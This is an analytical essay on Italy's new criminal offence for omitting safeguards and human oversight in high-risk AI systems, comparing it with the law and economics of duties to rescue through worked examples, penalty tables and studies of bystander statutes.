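| Conduct | Danger to life, or to public or individual safety | Danger to state security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intentional omission by a developer | 1 to 5 years | 2 to 8 years |
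| Grossly negligent omission by a developer | 8 months to 4 years 2 months | 1 year 4 months to 6 years 8 months |
| Tampering with a high-risk system | 2 to 6 years | 3 to 10 years |

A summary of the final decree on the legal site Mondaq (2026) implies that the two ranges in the first row also apply to deployers, but doesn't give figures for deployers. Courts can suspend sentences of up to two years, so a first offender sentenced near the bottom of a range might not go to prison.

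The maximum sentence for gross negligence is only ten months shorter than for deliberate omission, so a developer gains little by failing to consider an obvious safeguard.

According to the government's notes, the tampering offence covers outsiders who interfere with a system they don't lawfully control, such as hackers. It shouldn't discourage releases much, because it punishes what someone else does to the system. The US technology company Meta objected in a memorandum to two committees of the lower house, *Dlgs di adeguamento della normativa nazionale alle disposizioni dell'AI Act*, that the draft didn't define tampering and that the word might cover routine updates. If courts read it that way, developers would have a reason to delay patches, which would work against the law's safety aim. The notes make that reading unlikely, but the draft offence itself doesn't include the limit to outsiders.

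Companies can also be punished, under Decree 231 of 2001, if senior staff or people working under them commit the offence in the company's interest or for its benefit. The fine is 600 to 1,000 "quotas". Each quota is worth between about €258 and €1,549, depending on the company's finances, so the fine ranges from about €155,000 to €1.55 million. That is small for a large company, and well below the fines of €15 million or more that the AI Act allows for breaches of its high-risk rules.

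Courts can also suspend or revoke a company's licences, bar it from public contracts and subsidies, and forbid it to advertise. The government left out the harshest measure in Decree 231, a ban on doing business, because it considered this disproportionate. Rinaldini points out that a company can be liable even when nobody can identify the individual offender, which may often happen when a dozen teams have worked on a system. To defend itself, the company would need to document that its safety controls operated in practice.

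### A traffic-light controller without an override

Suppose a city buys an AI controller that reads camera images and sets the traffic lights at forty junctions. Its designers planned a switch that would let the control room return the lights to fixed timings, but the head of product cut it to meet the delivery date. One evening, a faulty camera leads the controller to show green in both directions at a crossroads for four minutes. Staff can see the problem on their screens but cannot stop it. Drivers brake in time to avoid a collision.

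The controller is high-risk. Open reports that the European Commission gives almost exactly this example, and that a system that analyses traffic flows without controlling the lights is not high-risk. The missing switch is an omitted oversight measure because it would have let a person intervene. Green lights in both directions clearly endanger people's lives, and the lack of a crash is no defence.

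The prosecutor would still have to connect the danger to the omission. The camera started the fault, but staff with a switch might have ended it in twenty seconds, so the omission probably accounts for most of the four minutes it lasted. If the lights had corrected themselves after two seconds, nobody could have reacted in time, so the missing switch would have made no difference.

The head of product knew what he was cutting, so he could face one to five years in prison. If nobody on the team had thought of an override, a court might well call that gross negligence, because an override is a basic precaution for a machine that controls traffic. But if the controller had an override switch that failed because of an obscure bug despite decent testing, the developers would have been ordinarily careless at most, and would not have committed the offence.

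A developer that omits the same switch but never has a faulty camera will probably escape punishment, however careless it was. This lowers the expected sanction (the penalty multiplied by the chance that it is imposed). Still, including a switch is a small burden compared with even a small risk of prison, so a manager who knows about the article would presumably keep the switch. The city would then get the controller with a switch, perhaps a few weeks late. Developers would take more care, and the number of controllers would stay about the same.

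The developer could also change the product so that it only recommends timings and a traffic officer sets the lights. This might take it out of the high-risk class, and therefore out of the article's scope. Any gain in street safety would depend on the officer checking the recommendations instead of accepting them automatically.

### From the June draft to the final text

The government's biggest change was for deployers. The June draft covered professional use in the same way as design, training, production and marketing. A deployer such as a hospital or city could therefore have committed the offence by omitting either technical safeguards or human oversight, even if it did so through gross negligence. Under the final text, according to Mondaq, deployers commit the offence only if they intentionally omit human oversight.

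Suppose the controller has a working switch, but the city leaves the control room empty at night to save on wages. If the lights then fail and endanger drivers, the official who made that decision could be prosecuted under either version. If the room was empty because of a grossly careless mistake in the staff rota, only the draft would have covered the mistake.

Cities and hospitals therefore have less reason to avoid buying high-risk systems, or to check that their oversight works, than they would have had under the draft. An official who never asks whether anyone is monitoring a system overnight is probably safer from prosecution than one who asks, learns that nobody is, and does nothing. Ignorance protects developers less, because they can still be prosecuted for gross negligence. Since fewer deployers can be prosecuted, developers are now the more likely defendants after an accident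 that involves mistakes by both.

The second change fixed a contradiction. The draft listed danger to public safety under both the one-to-five-year and two-to-eight-year sentencing ranges, while the final text lists it only under the lower one. So a developer whose controller endangers thousands of drivers faces the same range as one whose device endangers a single patient, unless state security is also at stake. This weakens the incentive to take safety measures for developers whose systems could hurt the most people, although a judge can still sentence them near the top of the range.

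A third possible difference is that the draft required a "concrete" danger, meaning one that actually arose in the particular case, while Mondaq, Open and Domani mention only "danger" when describing the final text. Dropping the word would probably change little, because danger must still result from the omission, and the government's notes say that Parliament's mandate required the danger to be concrete.

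### Prison before the EU rules apply

Meta argued mainly that the offence was vague, unfair to defendants and too harshly punished. It also objected to the timing, because the threat of prison began in September 2026 but the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems have been postponed to December 2027 at the earliest. The draft didn't refer to any technical standard or offer a safe harbour, a set of steps that would guarantee a developer protection from prosecution. Meta argued that judges would therefore decide after the event which safeguards had been "suitable", and that an engineer couldn't know the answer when designing the system. In its view, this violates the principle, in both the Italian constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights, that people must be able to foresee what is criminal.

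Meta added that a company that fully complied with the AI Act in the 26 other member states could still be prosecuted in Italy for the same conduct. It said Denmark was the only other country to have introduced criminal provisions alongside the Act, and that those were limited to fines. The memorandum is wrong on at least two points. It gives the penalty for omissions as three to ten years, which was the draft's heaviest range for tampering, and says companies would face every business ban in Decree 231, although the draft left out the most severe one.

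One argument in favour of the offence is that it requires gross negligence, which is much more than a technical mistake. The government defends this threshold in its notes, arguing that AI changes quickly and several sets of standards coexist, so it would be wrong to criminalise every departure from one of them. Rinaldini also thinks the offence is reasonably narrow because it is limited to high-risk systems and real dangers, though she worries that courts might read gross negligence too broadly.

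This reply is convincing for the missing switch, since no engineer needs a European standard to know that a traffic controller should have one, but less convincing for how many kinds of camera failure the developer should have tested. The threshold of gross negligence also doesn't protect someone who acts intentionally. A team that discusses a safeguard, decides it isn't worth having and writes down its reasons has omitted it knowingly. If a court later decides the safeguard was necessary, prosecutors could use those notes as evidence.

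The government says it took the gross negligence threshold from a 2017 law on medical malpractice. But that law also gives doctors some protection if they follow official clinical guidelines, and AI developers have no equivalent. European technical standards might eventually serve the same purpose as those guidelines.

The article can also be read in a way that avoids the timing problem for now. It covers technical measures "provided for" the design, training, production or marketing of high-risk systems. If those measures are the ones in the AI Act, a developer may have little to omit until the Act's requirements apply. The rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't apply yet either. The parent law, Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), supports this reading because it creates no obligations for AI systems beyond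 those in the Act. On this reading, nobody could be convicted over the traffic controller before 2 December 2027.

A prosecutor would answer that the AI Act's text has defined high-risk systems since 2024, and that ordinary engineering practice can show which safeguards are needed. The defence's argument seems stronger, since Italian courts may not extend criminal laws by analogy. But until a court decides, a company's lawyers can't promise its engineers that they are safe from prosecution, so the offence might influence cautious companies even if it can't yet be enforced.

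### Frontier models mostly fall outside

The Italian offence covers high-risk systems, not general-purpose models as such. A company doesn't put a high-risk system on the market merely by training and publishing a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). If another firm builds that model into a traffic control system, that firm will normally count as the developer of the high-risk system and will have to provide the safeguards.

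An engineer who found that her company's general coding assistant was helping people break into hospital networks would have little reason to worry about Article 437-bis. Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, and criminal misuse doesn't make a general coding assistant high-risk. For the same reason, Meta's complaint that developers can't foresee every malicious use of a general-purpose system seems overstated.

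The offence would cover a frontier developer that sold its own product for a high-risk use, such as deciding which emergency calls get an ambulance first. Its staff could be charged even if they worked abroad, because the Italian code treats an offence as committed in Italy when its consequences occur there. Extraditing an engineer from California would be difficult, though, because the conduct would normally have to be a crime in the United States too.

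So the offence has little to do with the dangers that the American frontier laws address, such as models that help build biological weapons or escape their developers' control. These dangers could threaten state security, and threatening it carries Italy's heaviest penalties, but the article does not cover most of the models that pose them.

### Early signs of an effect

Meta predicted that the threat of prison for engineers and compliance staff could lead companies to limit their systems' functions too much for the Italian market. That would reduce risky activity in Italy, along with some useful activity. Meta made this prediction while lobbying on a draft, and the final text is narrower in some respects. Meta didn't name any product it would restrict, and it expressly left open whether it develops or deploys high-risk systems.

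Rinaldini writes that if courts treated every technical error as a crime, the most prudent operators would leave the market. Fewer developers would remain, but they would be the ones least worried about prison, so the average system might become more dangerous. She gives this as a reason for the gross negligence threshold and hopes that courts will apply it strictly.

Early legal advice is mainly about care and paperwork. Mondaq advises companies to list their AI systems, check which are high-risk, assign responsibilities, and document their safeguards and human oversight. Rinaldini gives similar advice, and adds that a company with no high-risk systems may only need to record that finding. Neither recommends withdrawing a product. The advice gives companies a reason to classify borderline systems as low-risk, since that spares them much of the work.

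The articles in Open and Domani, published after the offence came into force, mention no prosecution and no product withdrawn because of it. They appeared too early to be good evidence of whether the offence is having an effect. The offence isn't retroactive, so a developer can't be punished for marketing a system without safeguards before 30 September 2026. By December it had been in force for little more than two months, and criminal investigations in Italy are normally secret in their early stages.

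## How a duty to act changes the amount of risky activity

Meta's warning that companies might hold products back from Italy is a version of an argument that Landes and Posner first made about drowning swimmers. *Salvors, Finders, Good Samaritans, and Other Rescuers* (1978) tries to explain why American courts impose no general duty to rescue strangers. It suggests that such a duty works like a tax on being in places where people need rescuing, so people would avoid those places.

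### The swimmer who stays away

Some people would rescue a stranger without any law, and a duty to rescue doesn't change what they do once they see someone in trouble. It matters for people who would otherwise do less than the law demands. Suppose a court would make such a person pay for the victim's whole loss. If helping would burden him less than paying, and courts make no mistakes, he will help. So far, the duty looks attractive, because the threat alone gets him to help and nobody has to pay.

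But he also chooses beforehand whether to spend the afternoon at a beach where poor swimmers get into difficulty or somewhere with nobody to rescue. The duty adds an expected burden to going to the beach, equal to the chance of meeting a drowning person multiplied by the extra burden that the duty would then put on him. If this is more than he would lose by going elsewhere, he goes elsewhere. More people stay away when there is a good alternative nearby, and when the law demands much more than they would have done anyway.

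When a strong swimmer leaves the beach, those who remain are more likely to have to help, so the duty burdens them more and they become more likely to leave too. The least helpful people leave first, but some generous people who would have rescued others without any law may follow. Landes and Posner add that a duty removes part of the reward for generosity, since a rescuer can no longer show that he acted out of kindness rather than fear of a lawsuit.

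A victim's chances of survival depend on whether a capable person sees him and then helps. Suppose that without a duty, strong swimmers notice 80% of the people in trouble and help half of those they notice, so 40% survive. With a duty, they help everyone they notice, but some may stay away to avoid the duty. Survival rises to 50% if they still notice half of the people in trouble, but falls to 30% if they notice only 30%. Landes and Posner accept that they can't determine from theory which will happen. They claim only that having no duty may be the efficient rule.

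They apply the same reasoning to businesses. If shipping companies had to rescue pleasure boats, their costs would rise, and some would choose quieter routes or other work. Professional salvage firms would leave the business if they had to work for nothing. How many companies leave depends on how often they meet someone in danger, what share of their total costs comes from rescues, and how easily customers would go elsewhere if prices rose.

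Much of continental Europe requires people to perform easy rescues. As Landes and Posner describe these rules, rescuers can recover their expenses, which keeps the burden of the duty small. Countries may have different rules simply because their lawmakers made different guesses about how people would behave.

### Replies to the tax argument

Hasen (1995), in *The efficient duty to rescue*, objected that the same person can be a rescuer one day and a victim the next. Grush (1998), in *The Inefficiency of the No-Duty-to-Rescue Rule and a Proposed "Similar Risk" Alternative*, gives the example of a strong swimmer called Beth. On each trip to the beach, she has a 1% chance of being involved in a rescue, four times out of five as the rescuer and otherwise as the person drowning. A rescue costs her $100, and she values her life at $1 million. On average, the duty costs her 80 cents a trip, while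 the lack of a duty costs her $2,000. She would therefore welcome the duty and wouldn't change beaches to avoid it.

The $2,000 is much too high because it is calculated as if nobody would ever rescue anyone without a legal duty. But even if 99 people in 100 would help Beth anyway, the lack of a duty would still cost her $20 a swim, so Hasen's point still holds.

Grush has other objections that hold even if rescuers never need rescuing themselves. Changing beaches, jobs or cities is expensive, so many people will stay. In his example, a pedestrian can save a life worth $1 million by warning someone about a falling bowling ball, at a cost of $1,000. On his figures, the duty would do more harm than good only if more than 99.9% of potential rescuers stayed away. This calculation counts every rescue by the people who stay as a benefit of the law, although Landes and Posner's altruists would have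 made many of them anyway.

Grush adds that potential victims can follow their potential rescuers. If a karate expert changes his route home to avoid having to defend strangers, the strangers have a much stronger reason to follow him than he has to avoid them. The argument is clever, but it is hard to imagine people doing this in practice, and Grush concedes that it works only if the victims know where the expert went.

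These replies make a duty on swimmers look fairly sensible, but they are less useful for AI, because a developer is rarely the victim of its own system and so wouldn't welcome the duty as Beth does. Grush would impose a duty only on people who run a similar risk to the victim's. For example, sailors would have to save each other, but a landowner wouldn't have to warn a trespasser about dangerous machinery, because she is unlikely to need the same warning from him. Taken literally, this rule wouldn't require the company whose model helped people break into hospital networks to help the hospitals. That seems wrong, because the company helped create the danger, and Grush notes that courts already make an exception for such cases.

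### A developer who stays away

The withdrawal that Landes and Posner count as a cost of the law may be a benefit when the law applies to AI developers. A strong swimmer who stays at home leaves the drowning person with one rescuer fewer, but a developer who doesn't release a dangerous system prevents the danger it would have created.

Hylton builds a general theory on this kind of difference. He sorts legal rules by what they do to the amount of an activity:

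- A ban stops it.
- Strict liability taxes it.
- A negligence rule leaves it alone as long as people are careful.
- The absence of any duty subsidises it, because people don't even have to pay for being careful.

In Hylton's example, a man reading a book on the beach puts nobody at risk, so a duty to rescue would burden a harmless activity. Hylton does accept a duty to rescue for people whose own conduct created the danger.

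Hylton chooses between the rules by comparing the harm an activity does to outsiders with the good it does them. He favours strict liability if the harm is much greater, negligence if the two are about equal, and no duty if the benefits are much greater. The law should forbid conduct that does more harm than good however little of it there is, such as driving against the traffic.

A case Hylton discusses shows that the comparison needs a baseline. In *Hoff v. Vacaville Unified School District* (1998), a student drove recklessly out of a school car park and injured a pedestrian. The court found that the school had no duty to supervise him. Hylton agrees, because the school hadn't added to the risk that the state already accepted when it licensed young drivers. A developer could make a similar argument if free tools already wrote the same hacking code as its model. This could be a good defence,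 but the developer would need evidence that the tools were as good.

Duties also work better when it's clear who should act. Harel and Jacob, in *An Economic Rationale for the Legal Treatment of Omissions in Tort Law*, point out that if a court divides the cost of an accident among everyone who could have prevented it, each person has less reason to do so. Fifty sunbathers who watch a drowning might each expect to pay a fiftieth of the cost, whereas a single injurer would pay all of it. Landes and Posner likewise accept that it makes sense to blame the person who caused the emergency, because courts then make fewer mistakes about who is responsible. *Liability for omissions in tort law*, a review of the economic literature, describes later work arguing that a duty may be efficient where the potential rescuer has a special relationship with the injurer or the victim.

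A developer is usually more like the single injurer than the sunbathers, but not always. Another firm may have built the model into a product, a third may run the servers, and the hospital may have ignored a security update. If each expects the others to pay part of the damages, the developer's incentive is weaker.

Weinrib (1980), in *The Case for a Duty to Rescue*, traces the usual no-duty rule to the distinction between inflicting harm and failing to prevent it. That distinction gives little protection to a developer that keeps a dangerous system running. The economic and legal reasons for excusing a passer-by are therefore both weak when applied to such a developer, but it is still unclear how much a duty would change.

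### A developer's calculation

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release an AI system that might turn out to be dangerous. The figures below are invented, and amounts are in millions of euros.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p | chance that the released system is dangerous | 0.1 |
| h | harm it then does if nobody intervenes | 1,000 |
| r | share of that harm that intervening prevents | 0.8 |
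| k | cost of intervening, such as lost income | 200 |
| s | share of any harm that the developer has to pay for | 0.1 |
| F | expected sanction for ignoring the danger | 150 |

The company notices every danger in time and cares only about money. (Real companies can also avoid noticing.)

Without a duty to intervene, ignoring the danger costs the company its share of the harm:

sh = 0.1 × 1,000 = 100

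Intervening costs it 200, plus its share of the harm that still happens:

k + s(1 − r)h = 200 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 220

So the company ignores the danger. It has a one-in-ten chance of having to pay the 100, so the expected cost of a release is 10. The company releases any system that it expects to bring in more than that.

With the duty, ignoring the danger costs the company sh + F, or 250, so it intervenes instead, which costs 220. The expected cost of a release is now 22, so the company no longer releases systems worth between 10 and 22 to it. In general, the company's cost when danger appears is the smaller of k + s(1 − r)h and sh + F, and it multiplies this cost by p when deciding whether to release.

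Other people gain much more than the company loses. Without the duty, each release causes expected harm of 100. With the duty, society's expected loss per release is 0.1 × (200 + 200) = 40, which covers the cost of intervening and the remaining fifth of the harm.

Suppose the company has a hundred possible systems, whose value to it is spread evenly from 0 to 100. It would release 90 without the duty, at a total cost to society of 9,000, and 78 with it, at a total cost of 3,120. Releasing twelve fewer systems accounts for 1,200 of the reduction, and intervening when any of the other 78 proves dangerous accounts for the remaining 4,680. So about four fifths of the benefit comes from more care rather than fewer systems. That share would be smaller if many of the systems were only just worth releasing, because a small extra cost would then stop a lot of them.

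### What makes the effect larger or smaller

Intervening saves the company srh, its share of the harm prevented. Here, intervening saves the company 80 but costs it 200, so complying with the duty leaves it 120 worse off. The duty therefore adds 0.1 × 120 = 12 to the expected cost of a release.

If intervening cost less than 80, the company would do it anyway and the duty would have no effect on releases. A patch that takes a week to write might well cost less than that. The same is true if the company has to pay for more than a quarter of the harm, since intervening would then save it more than 200. A duty matters most when intervening is expensive, such as withdrawing a popular product, and the company would otherwise leave others with most of the damage.

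The sanction has to exceed 120 to make the company intervene. With a sanction of 100, the company would ignore the danger, because ignoring it would cost 200 in total and intervening would cost 220. The expected cost of a release would rise from 10 to 20, so the company would release only 80 of the hundred systems, each as dangerous as before. A weak duty to intervene can thus reduce the number of risky systems released without making any of them safer.

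For comparison, the EU AI Act's fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover can exceed €120 million only for companies with a turnover above €4 billion. If a company expects to escape punishment half the time, rather than being certain of it, the expected fine can exceed €120 million only if its turnover is above €8 billion. A smaller company in this example would save money by breaking the law, unless an authority ordered it to withdraw the system.

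Once the sanction F is above 120, the company intervenes and never pays it, so the expected cost of a release is 22 whether F is 150 or 15,000. On this reasoning, a harsh penalty shouldn't discourage releases any more than one just large enough to make the company intervene.

That changes if companies can break the duty by mistake. Hylton cites the legal scholar Mark Grady, who argued that a duty requiring almost constant attention often works like strict liability, because hardly anyone can keep it up perfectly. Monitoring a popular AI system seems to be that kind of task. Suppose the company intends to obey but overlooks one danger in ten, and pays both its share of the harm and the sanction when it does. Raising the sanction from 150 to 2,000 then raises the expected cost of a release from 22.3 to about 41. So a severe penalty may discourage releases mainly because managers fear their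 own mistakes.

A duty to report usually has a smaller effect. Suppose a report costs the company 40, mostly because customers leave when the news gets out, and allows an authority to warn enough hospitals to prevent 30% of the harm. The company wouldn't report voluntarily, but a modest sanction would make it do so. The expected cost of a release would rise from 10 to 11, so only one of the hundred systems would go unreleased. The cost to society would fall from 100 to 74 per release.

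The effect of a duty also depends on when the company learns about it. Consider a system that will cost 85 to train and bring in 100 after release. Before training, the project is worth 15, which is less than 22, so a company that knows about the duty won't start. If the company learns of the duty only after training, it has already spent the 85 and would give up 100 by not releasing, so it will almost certainly release the system. A new duty would therefore affect which systems companies begin to build before it affected the release of finished ones.

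### Making the developer pay for all the harm

Even with the duty, the company releases systems worth between 22 and 40 to it, though each costs society 40. It does this because other people still bear 18 of that cost, which is their nine-tenths share of the harm that intervening doesn't prevent.

Strict liability with full payment would solve this. If s is 1, ignoring the danger costs the company 1,000 and intervening costs it 400, so it intervenes without any separate duty. Its expected cost from a release is then 40, the same as society's, so it drops every system worth less than 40. The company would both respond to danger and decide about releases correctly, as long as the system brings outsiders no benefit.

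But the duty works only if the company can pay damages. Suppose it runs the system through a subsidiary from which victims can collect at most 250, while the parent company bears the loss of income from withdrawing the product. Ignoring the danger now costs the company 250 and intervening costs it 400, so it ignores the danger, and each release again costs society 100. A fine might not help, because the subsidiary couldn't pay that either.

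Victims also have to prove what caused their loss. A hospital would need to show that the attackers used code from this model, and that they couldn't have done as well with another model or on their own. If victims succeed one time in ten, the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, so liability alone again gives it too little reason to intervene. An authority enforcing a duty to intervene may only have to show that the company knew about the danger and left the system running, without connecting the model to any particular break-in. This is probably the best economic argument for having a duty to intervene as well as liability.

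### When a dropped project is a loss

Now suppose each release also gives the public a benefit of 50 that the company can't charge for. A medical system might give researchers useful data, for example. To keep the sums simple, assume the public receives this benefit even if the company later withdraws the system.

Without the duty, the company releases a system worth 15 to it and ignores any danger, so society loses 35 (15 + 50 − 100). With the duty, the company drops the system, and society neither gains nor loses. Society would have gained 25 if the company had released it and intervened when necessary. Dropping the system is therefore worse than releasing it carefully, but better than what would have happened without the duty. It would be worse than having no duty only if the public benefit exceeded 85.

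The next table applies each rule to the same hundred systems. The net gain is the value to the company plus any public benefit, minus the harm and the cost of intervening. Fines and damages don't count, because they only move money from one party to another.

| Rule | What the company does about danger | Systems released | Net gain with no public benefit | Net gain with a public benefit of 50 each |
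| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No duty | ignores it | 90 | −4,050 | 450 |
| Duty to intervene, sanction of 100 | ignores it and risks the sanction | 80 | −3,200 | 800 |
| Duty to intervene, sanction of 150 | intervenes | 78 | 1,638 | 5,538 |
| Strict liability, paid in full | intervenes | 60 | 1,800 | 4,800 |

Strict liability is slightly better than the duty if there is no public benefit, but worse if the benefit is 50. In the second case, the company releases too few systems because it pays for all the harm but isn't rewarded for the benefit to outsiders. Hylton gives much the same reason for treating a zoo more leniently than a man who keeps a lion in his garden. If the public benefit were exactly 18, it would equal the harm that others still bear under the duty, and the duty would produce the right number of releases.

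Nobody can measure the public benefit of an unreleased AI system this precisely, and companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate it. The size of the possible harm also matters. If a dangerous system did harm of 100,000 instead of 1,000, each release would cost society 2,020 even if the company intervened, far more than any of the hundred systems is worth. Hylton's reasoning would then favour a ban, at least until the system could be made less dangerous.

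### Rivals who take over

When one company drops a project, another may pick it up. This is often harmless if the rival is under the same duty. A system worth 15 to the first company may be worth 30 to a rival with more customers for it, and the rival will intervene if the system proves dangerous.

A rival outside the law's reach has no such duty. Suppose such rivals release all twelve systems that the duty stopped, and ignore any danger. The number of systems returns to 90, so the duty no longer reduces the amount of risky activity. It still makes the other 78 systems safer, and the total cost to society is 4,320, less than half of the original 9,000. If the rivals were also twice as likely to release something dangerous, the total would be 5,520. The duty would still be worth having, but it would not give legislators the reduction in risky systems they wanted.

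A duty that depends on where a company sells its systems, as the EU's does, makes this less likely, because foreign companies that want European customers have to obey it too. But it can't prevent harm from systems that are only available elsewhere, which an attacker in another country can use against a European hospital.

Displacement after a withdrawal could be more serious. When the company takes its model down, some people who were using it to break into hospitals will try another. If half the harm that the withdrawal prevents happens anyway through rivals' systems, the cost to society per release is 80 instead of 40. If three quarters does, the cost is 100, and the withdrawal has no net benefit. The company still pays 22 per release, so the duty discourages releases just as much.

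This somewhat overstates the problem, because honest customers will switch to other models too, so rivals will gain some of the income the company loses. A duty to report could also help, because if the authority passes on what the engineer found, other companies can block the same way of asking before the attackers reach them. Reporting and intervening together may prevent much more harm than intervening alone.

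### Users who count on being rescued

Landes and Posner noticed that a successful duty to rescue could make potential victims less careful. If swimmers expect someone to save them, more of them will swim at dangerous beaches and fewer will take precautions. Landes and Posner mention the possible remedy of holding people liable for not helping only if the victim took proper care.

Hylton discusses a similar problem on railways. In *Gladon v. Greater Cleveland Regional Transit Authority* (1996), two men beat up a passenger and left him on the tracks, where a train hit him. The court classed him as a trespasser and found that the railway had no duty to look out for him. Hylton sympathises with the man but defends the rule, because a duty to watch for trespassers would also protect people who run along the tracks for fun. It might encourage them, and it would make trains very expensive to operate.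 (He thinks the railway's right to keep people off its property is the more basic reason.)

For AI, this is mainly a problem with customers. A city that knows the maker must switch off a faulty traffic controller may decide to leave its control room empty at night. The hospitals in the hacking case are less likely to take less care, since they never chose the model and may not know that it exists. If careless users raised the harm from 1,000 to 1,500, the cost to society per release under the duty would rise from 40 to 50. The harm would have to reach 4,000 before the duty's benefit disappeared. Legislators can limit the problem by giving deployers their own duties, as Italy does.

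Customers reassured by the duty may also buy more. If they become willing to pay enough to raise the value of each release by more than the 12 that the duty adds to the company's costs, the company would release more systems than it did without the law.

A developer could often get the same result without a law by promising in its contracts to fix or withdraw dangerous systems. Hylton's account of landlords suggests why a law might still be needed. A tenant who can see the state of a flat can bargain for repairs or a lower rent, and a legal duty may only hinder that bargaining. People who hire a hall for one evening can't judge its condition, so the law protects them. Similarly, a hospital with good engineers may be able to negotiate an agreement about a diagnostic system, but a small clinic may not know which promises to ask for or whether the developer will keep them. The duty is most likely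 to increase sales to customers like the clinic. The extra systems would add to the total risk, but since each costs society 40 under the duty instead of 100, the company would have to release two and a half times as many to do the same damage as before.

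## What duty-to-rescue laws have done in practice

Landes and Posner's swimmers are hypothetical, but some places do require people to rescue strangers. Vermont has had such a law since 1967, and in Germany and France people who fail to help can go to prison. These laws are the obvious place to look for evidence of whether a duty to act makes people help more or makes them stay away.

### Phone calls and small fines

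The table compares seven of these laws. The details for American states come from *Duty to Rescue/Report Statutes*, a list on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Okumori (2022) describes the German offence, section 323c of the criminal code. *Bystander Legislation* (Guiora and Dyer, 2020) quotes the French one, article 223-6.

| Place | Who must act | What they must do | When they are excused | Maximum penalty |
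| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vermont | anyone who knows that another person faces grave physical harm | give reasonable help | danger to themselves, a clash with important duties to others, or someone else is helping | $100 fine |
| Minnesota | anyone at an emergency who knows of grave physical harm | give reasonable help, which can be a call for help | danger to anyone | petty misdemeanour |
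| Rhode Island | the same, and witnesses to certain violent crimes | give reasonable help, or report the crime | danger to anyone | 6 months in jail or a $1,000 fine |
| Massachusetts | anyone at the scene of a killing, rape or armed robbery | report it | danger to anyone | $2,500 fine |
| Ohio | anyone who knows of a felony or certain computer crimes | report it | some confidential and family relationships | fourth-degree misdemeanour |
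| Germany | anyone who could help in an emergency | help | significant personal risk, or a clash with other important duties | 1 year in prison or a fine |
| France | anyone who could help a person in peril | help or call for help | risk to anyone | 5 years in prison and a fine of 500,000 francs (about €76,000) |

None of these laws requires heroism. Vermont's highest court held in 1981 that the state's duty-to-rescue law doesn't require anyone to break up a fight. *Duty to Aid the Endangered Act*, a 1982 law review article, explains that Vermont's legislators were mainly worried about medical staff who hesitated to respond to emergencies. The law therefore also protects unpaid rescuers from lawsuits over ordinary carelessness. Fifteen years after it passed, nobody had settled whether its $100 fine was a criminal or civil penalty.

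The German offence is stricter in that, as Okumori notes, a bystander can be guilty even if it turns out that no help could have saved the victim. Italy's offence of omitting AI safeguards differs because the omission must have led to a danger.

Ohio's law applies even to people who weren't at the scene, and it covers some kinds of hacking. So an engineer in Ohio who learned that users of her company's model had broken into hospital networks might already have to tell the police. But the law wouldn't require her or her employer to change the model.

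### Hardly any prosecutions

American prosecutors seem to use duty-to-rescue laws very little, which makes these laws a poor test of how legal duties affect behavior. Guiora and Dyer contacted about 450 courthouses in the ten states with some kind of bystander law. Fewer than half replied, and about 60% of those couldn't search their records for charges under these laws. The remaining courthouses, fewer than 90, reported almost no charges in total.

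Guiora and Dyer, who want Utah to adopt such a law, take this as a sign that the laws don't flood the courts. They suggest that prosecutors have little interest in a minor offence that is hard to prove. The prosecutor has to show that the bystander knew what was happening and could have helped safely, and often only the bystander could confirm that.

Clear evidence makes a conviction easier. In 2016, an 83-year-old man collapsed at the entrance to a German bank, and three people stepped over him to use the cash machine. He died a week later. A surveillance camera had recorded them, and a court fined them the equivalent of $2,900 to $4,300 each.

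Breaking a minor duty can also support a much more serious charge. Guiora and Dyer describe a Hawaiian case in which a two-year-old girl died after a beating, and nobody could prove who had hit her. Her mother had a parent's duty to get medical help. The mother's boyfriend had no such duty, but Hawaii's bystander law required him to seek help for a badly injured crime victim. The court held that both adults had recklessly caused the death by failing to get help. A bystander in Hawaii who looked only at the fine could therefore underestimate his risk. Washington's supreme court, however, refused to let a failure to report a violent crime support a manslaughter charge.

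### Hyman's count of rescues

David Hyman, an American law professor, spent more than four years trying to find out how often Americans do and don't rescue each other, and published the results in the *Texas Law Review* in 2006. According to the University of Illinois' *Ordinary heroes abound, expansive study of U.S. rescues shows*, he gathered cases of non-rescue from news reports and other sources, and cases of rescue from the records of the Carnegie Hero Fund, the American Red Cross and about 20 other organisations that give awards for rescues or heroism.

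He found an average of 1.7 non-rescues a year nationwide, compared with 1,003 rescues that weren't risky, such as giving first aid, and 263 that endangered the rescuer. That is about 740 rescues for every non-rescue. About 100 people a year died trying to save someone else, six times as many as had died from non-rescues over the previous ten years combined.

Hyman concluded that Americans don't need a law to make them rescue each other and may be too willing to try. He suggested that school swimming lessons teach people when not to go into the water. A duty to rescue wouldn't prevent rescuers' deaths, but it wouldn't obviously add to them either, because the American statutes mostly excuse people from dangerous rescues.

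The ratio of rescues to non-rescues is less reliable than it looks because both counts are too low. People who win awards for rescues have usually done something dramatic, so a man who pulls a child out of a hotel pool probably goes uncounted. Someone who sees a stranger in trouble and walks away leaves even less of a record, unless a camera or another witness catches him, so the count of non-rescues is probably much further off. We also don't know from these counts how many emergencies had a capable bystander, so we can't say what share of people help.

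Hyman also asked whether rescue rates differed between states with and without a general duty to rescue, as he explained in *The Duty To Rescue, or How Kind Are Strangers?*, a post on the same law blog. Only Vermont, Rhode Island and Minnesota had one. They contain a little over 2% of the American population, so at the national rate they would together have about one documented non-rescue every 25 years. With so few cases, the count could hardly have shown an effect even if the laws had led every bystander to help. Rescues are easier to compare, since the three states would have around 30 documented ones a year, but ordinary variation would still hide the effect of a law that changed the behaviour of one bystander in twenty.

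The study is good evidence that Americans don't routinely leave strangers to die. It is much weaker evidence about what a legal duty does, and it doesn't count the people Landes and Posner worried about, such as a swimmer who stays at home to avoid the duty and so never faces the choice to rescue someone.

### Witnesses who come forward late

Volokh (1999), in *Duties to Rescue and the Anticooperative Effects of Law*, argued that duty-to-rescue laws could reduce the help that crime victims receive. He thought the usual debate left out witnesses who panic or hesitate at first but go to the police a day or a week later, and witnesses who never go to the police but answer honestly if officers come to their door.

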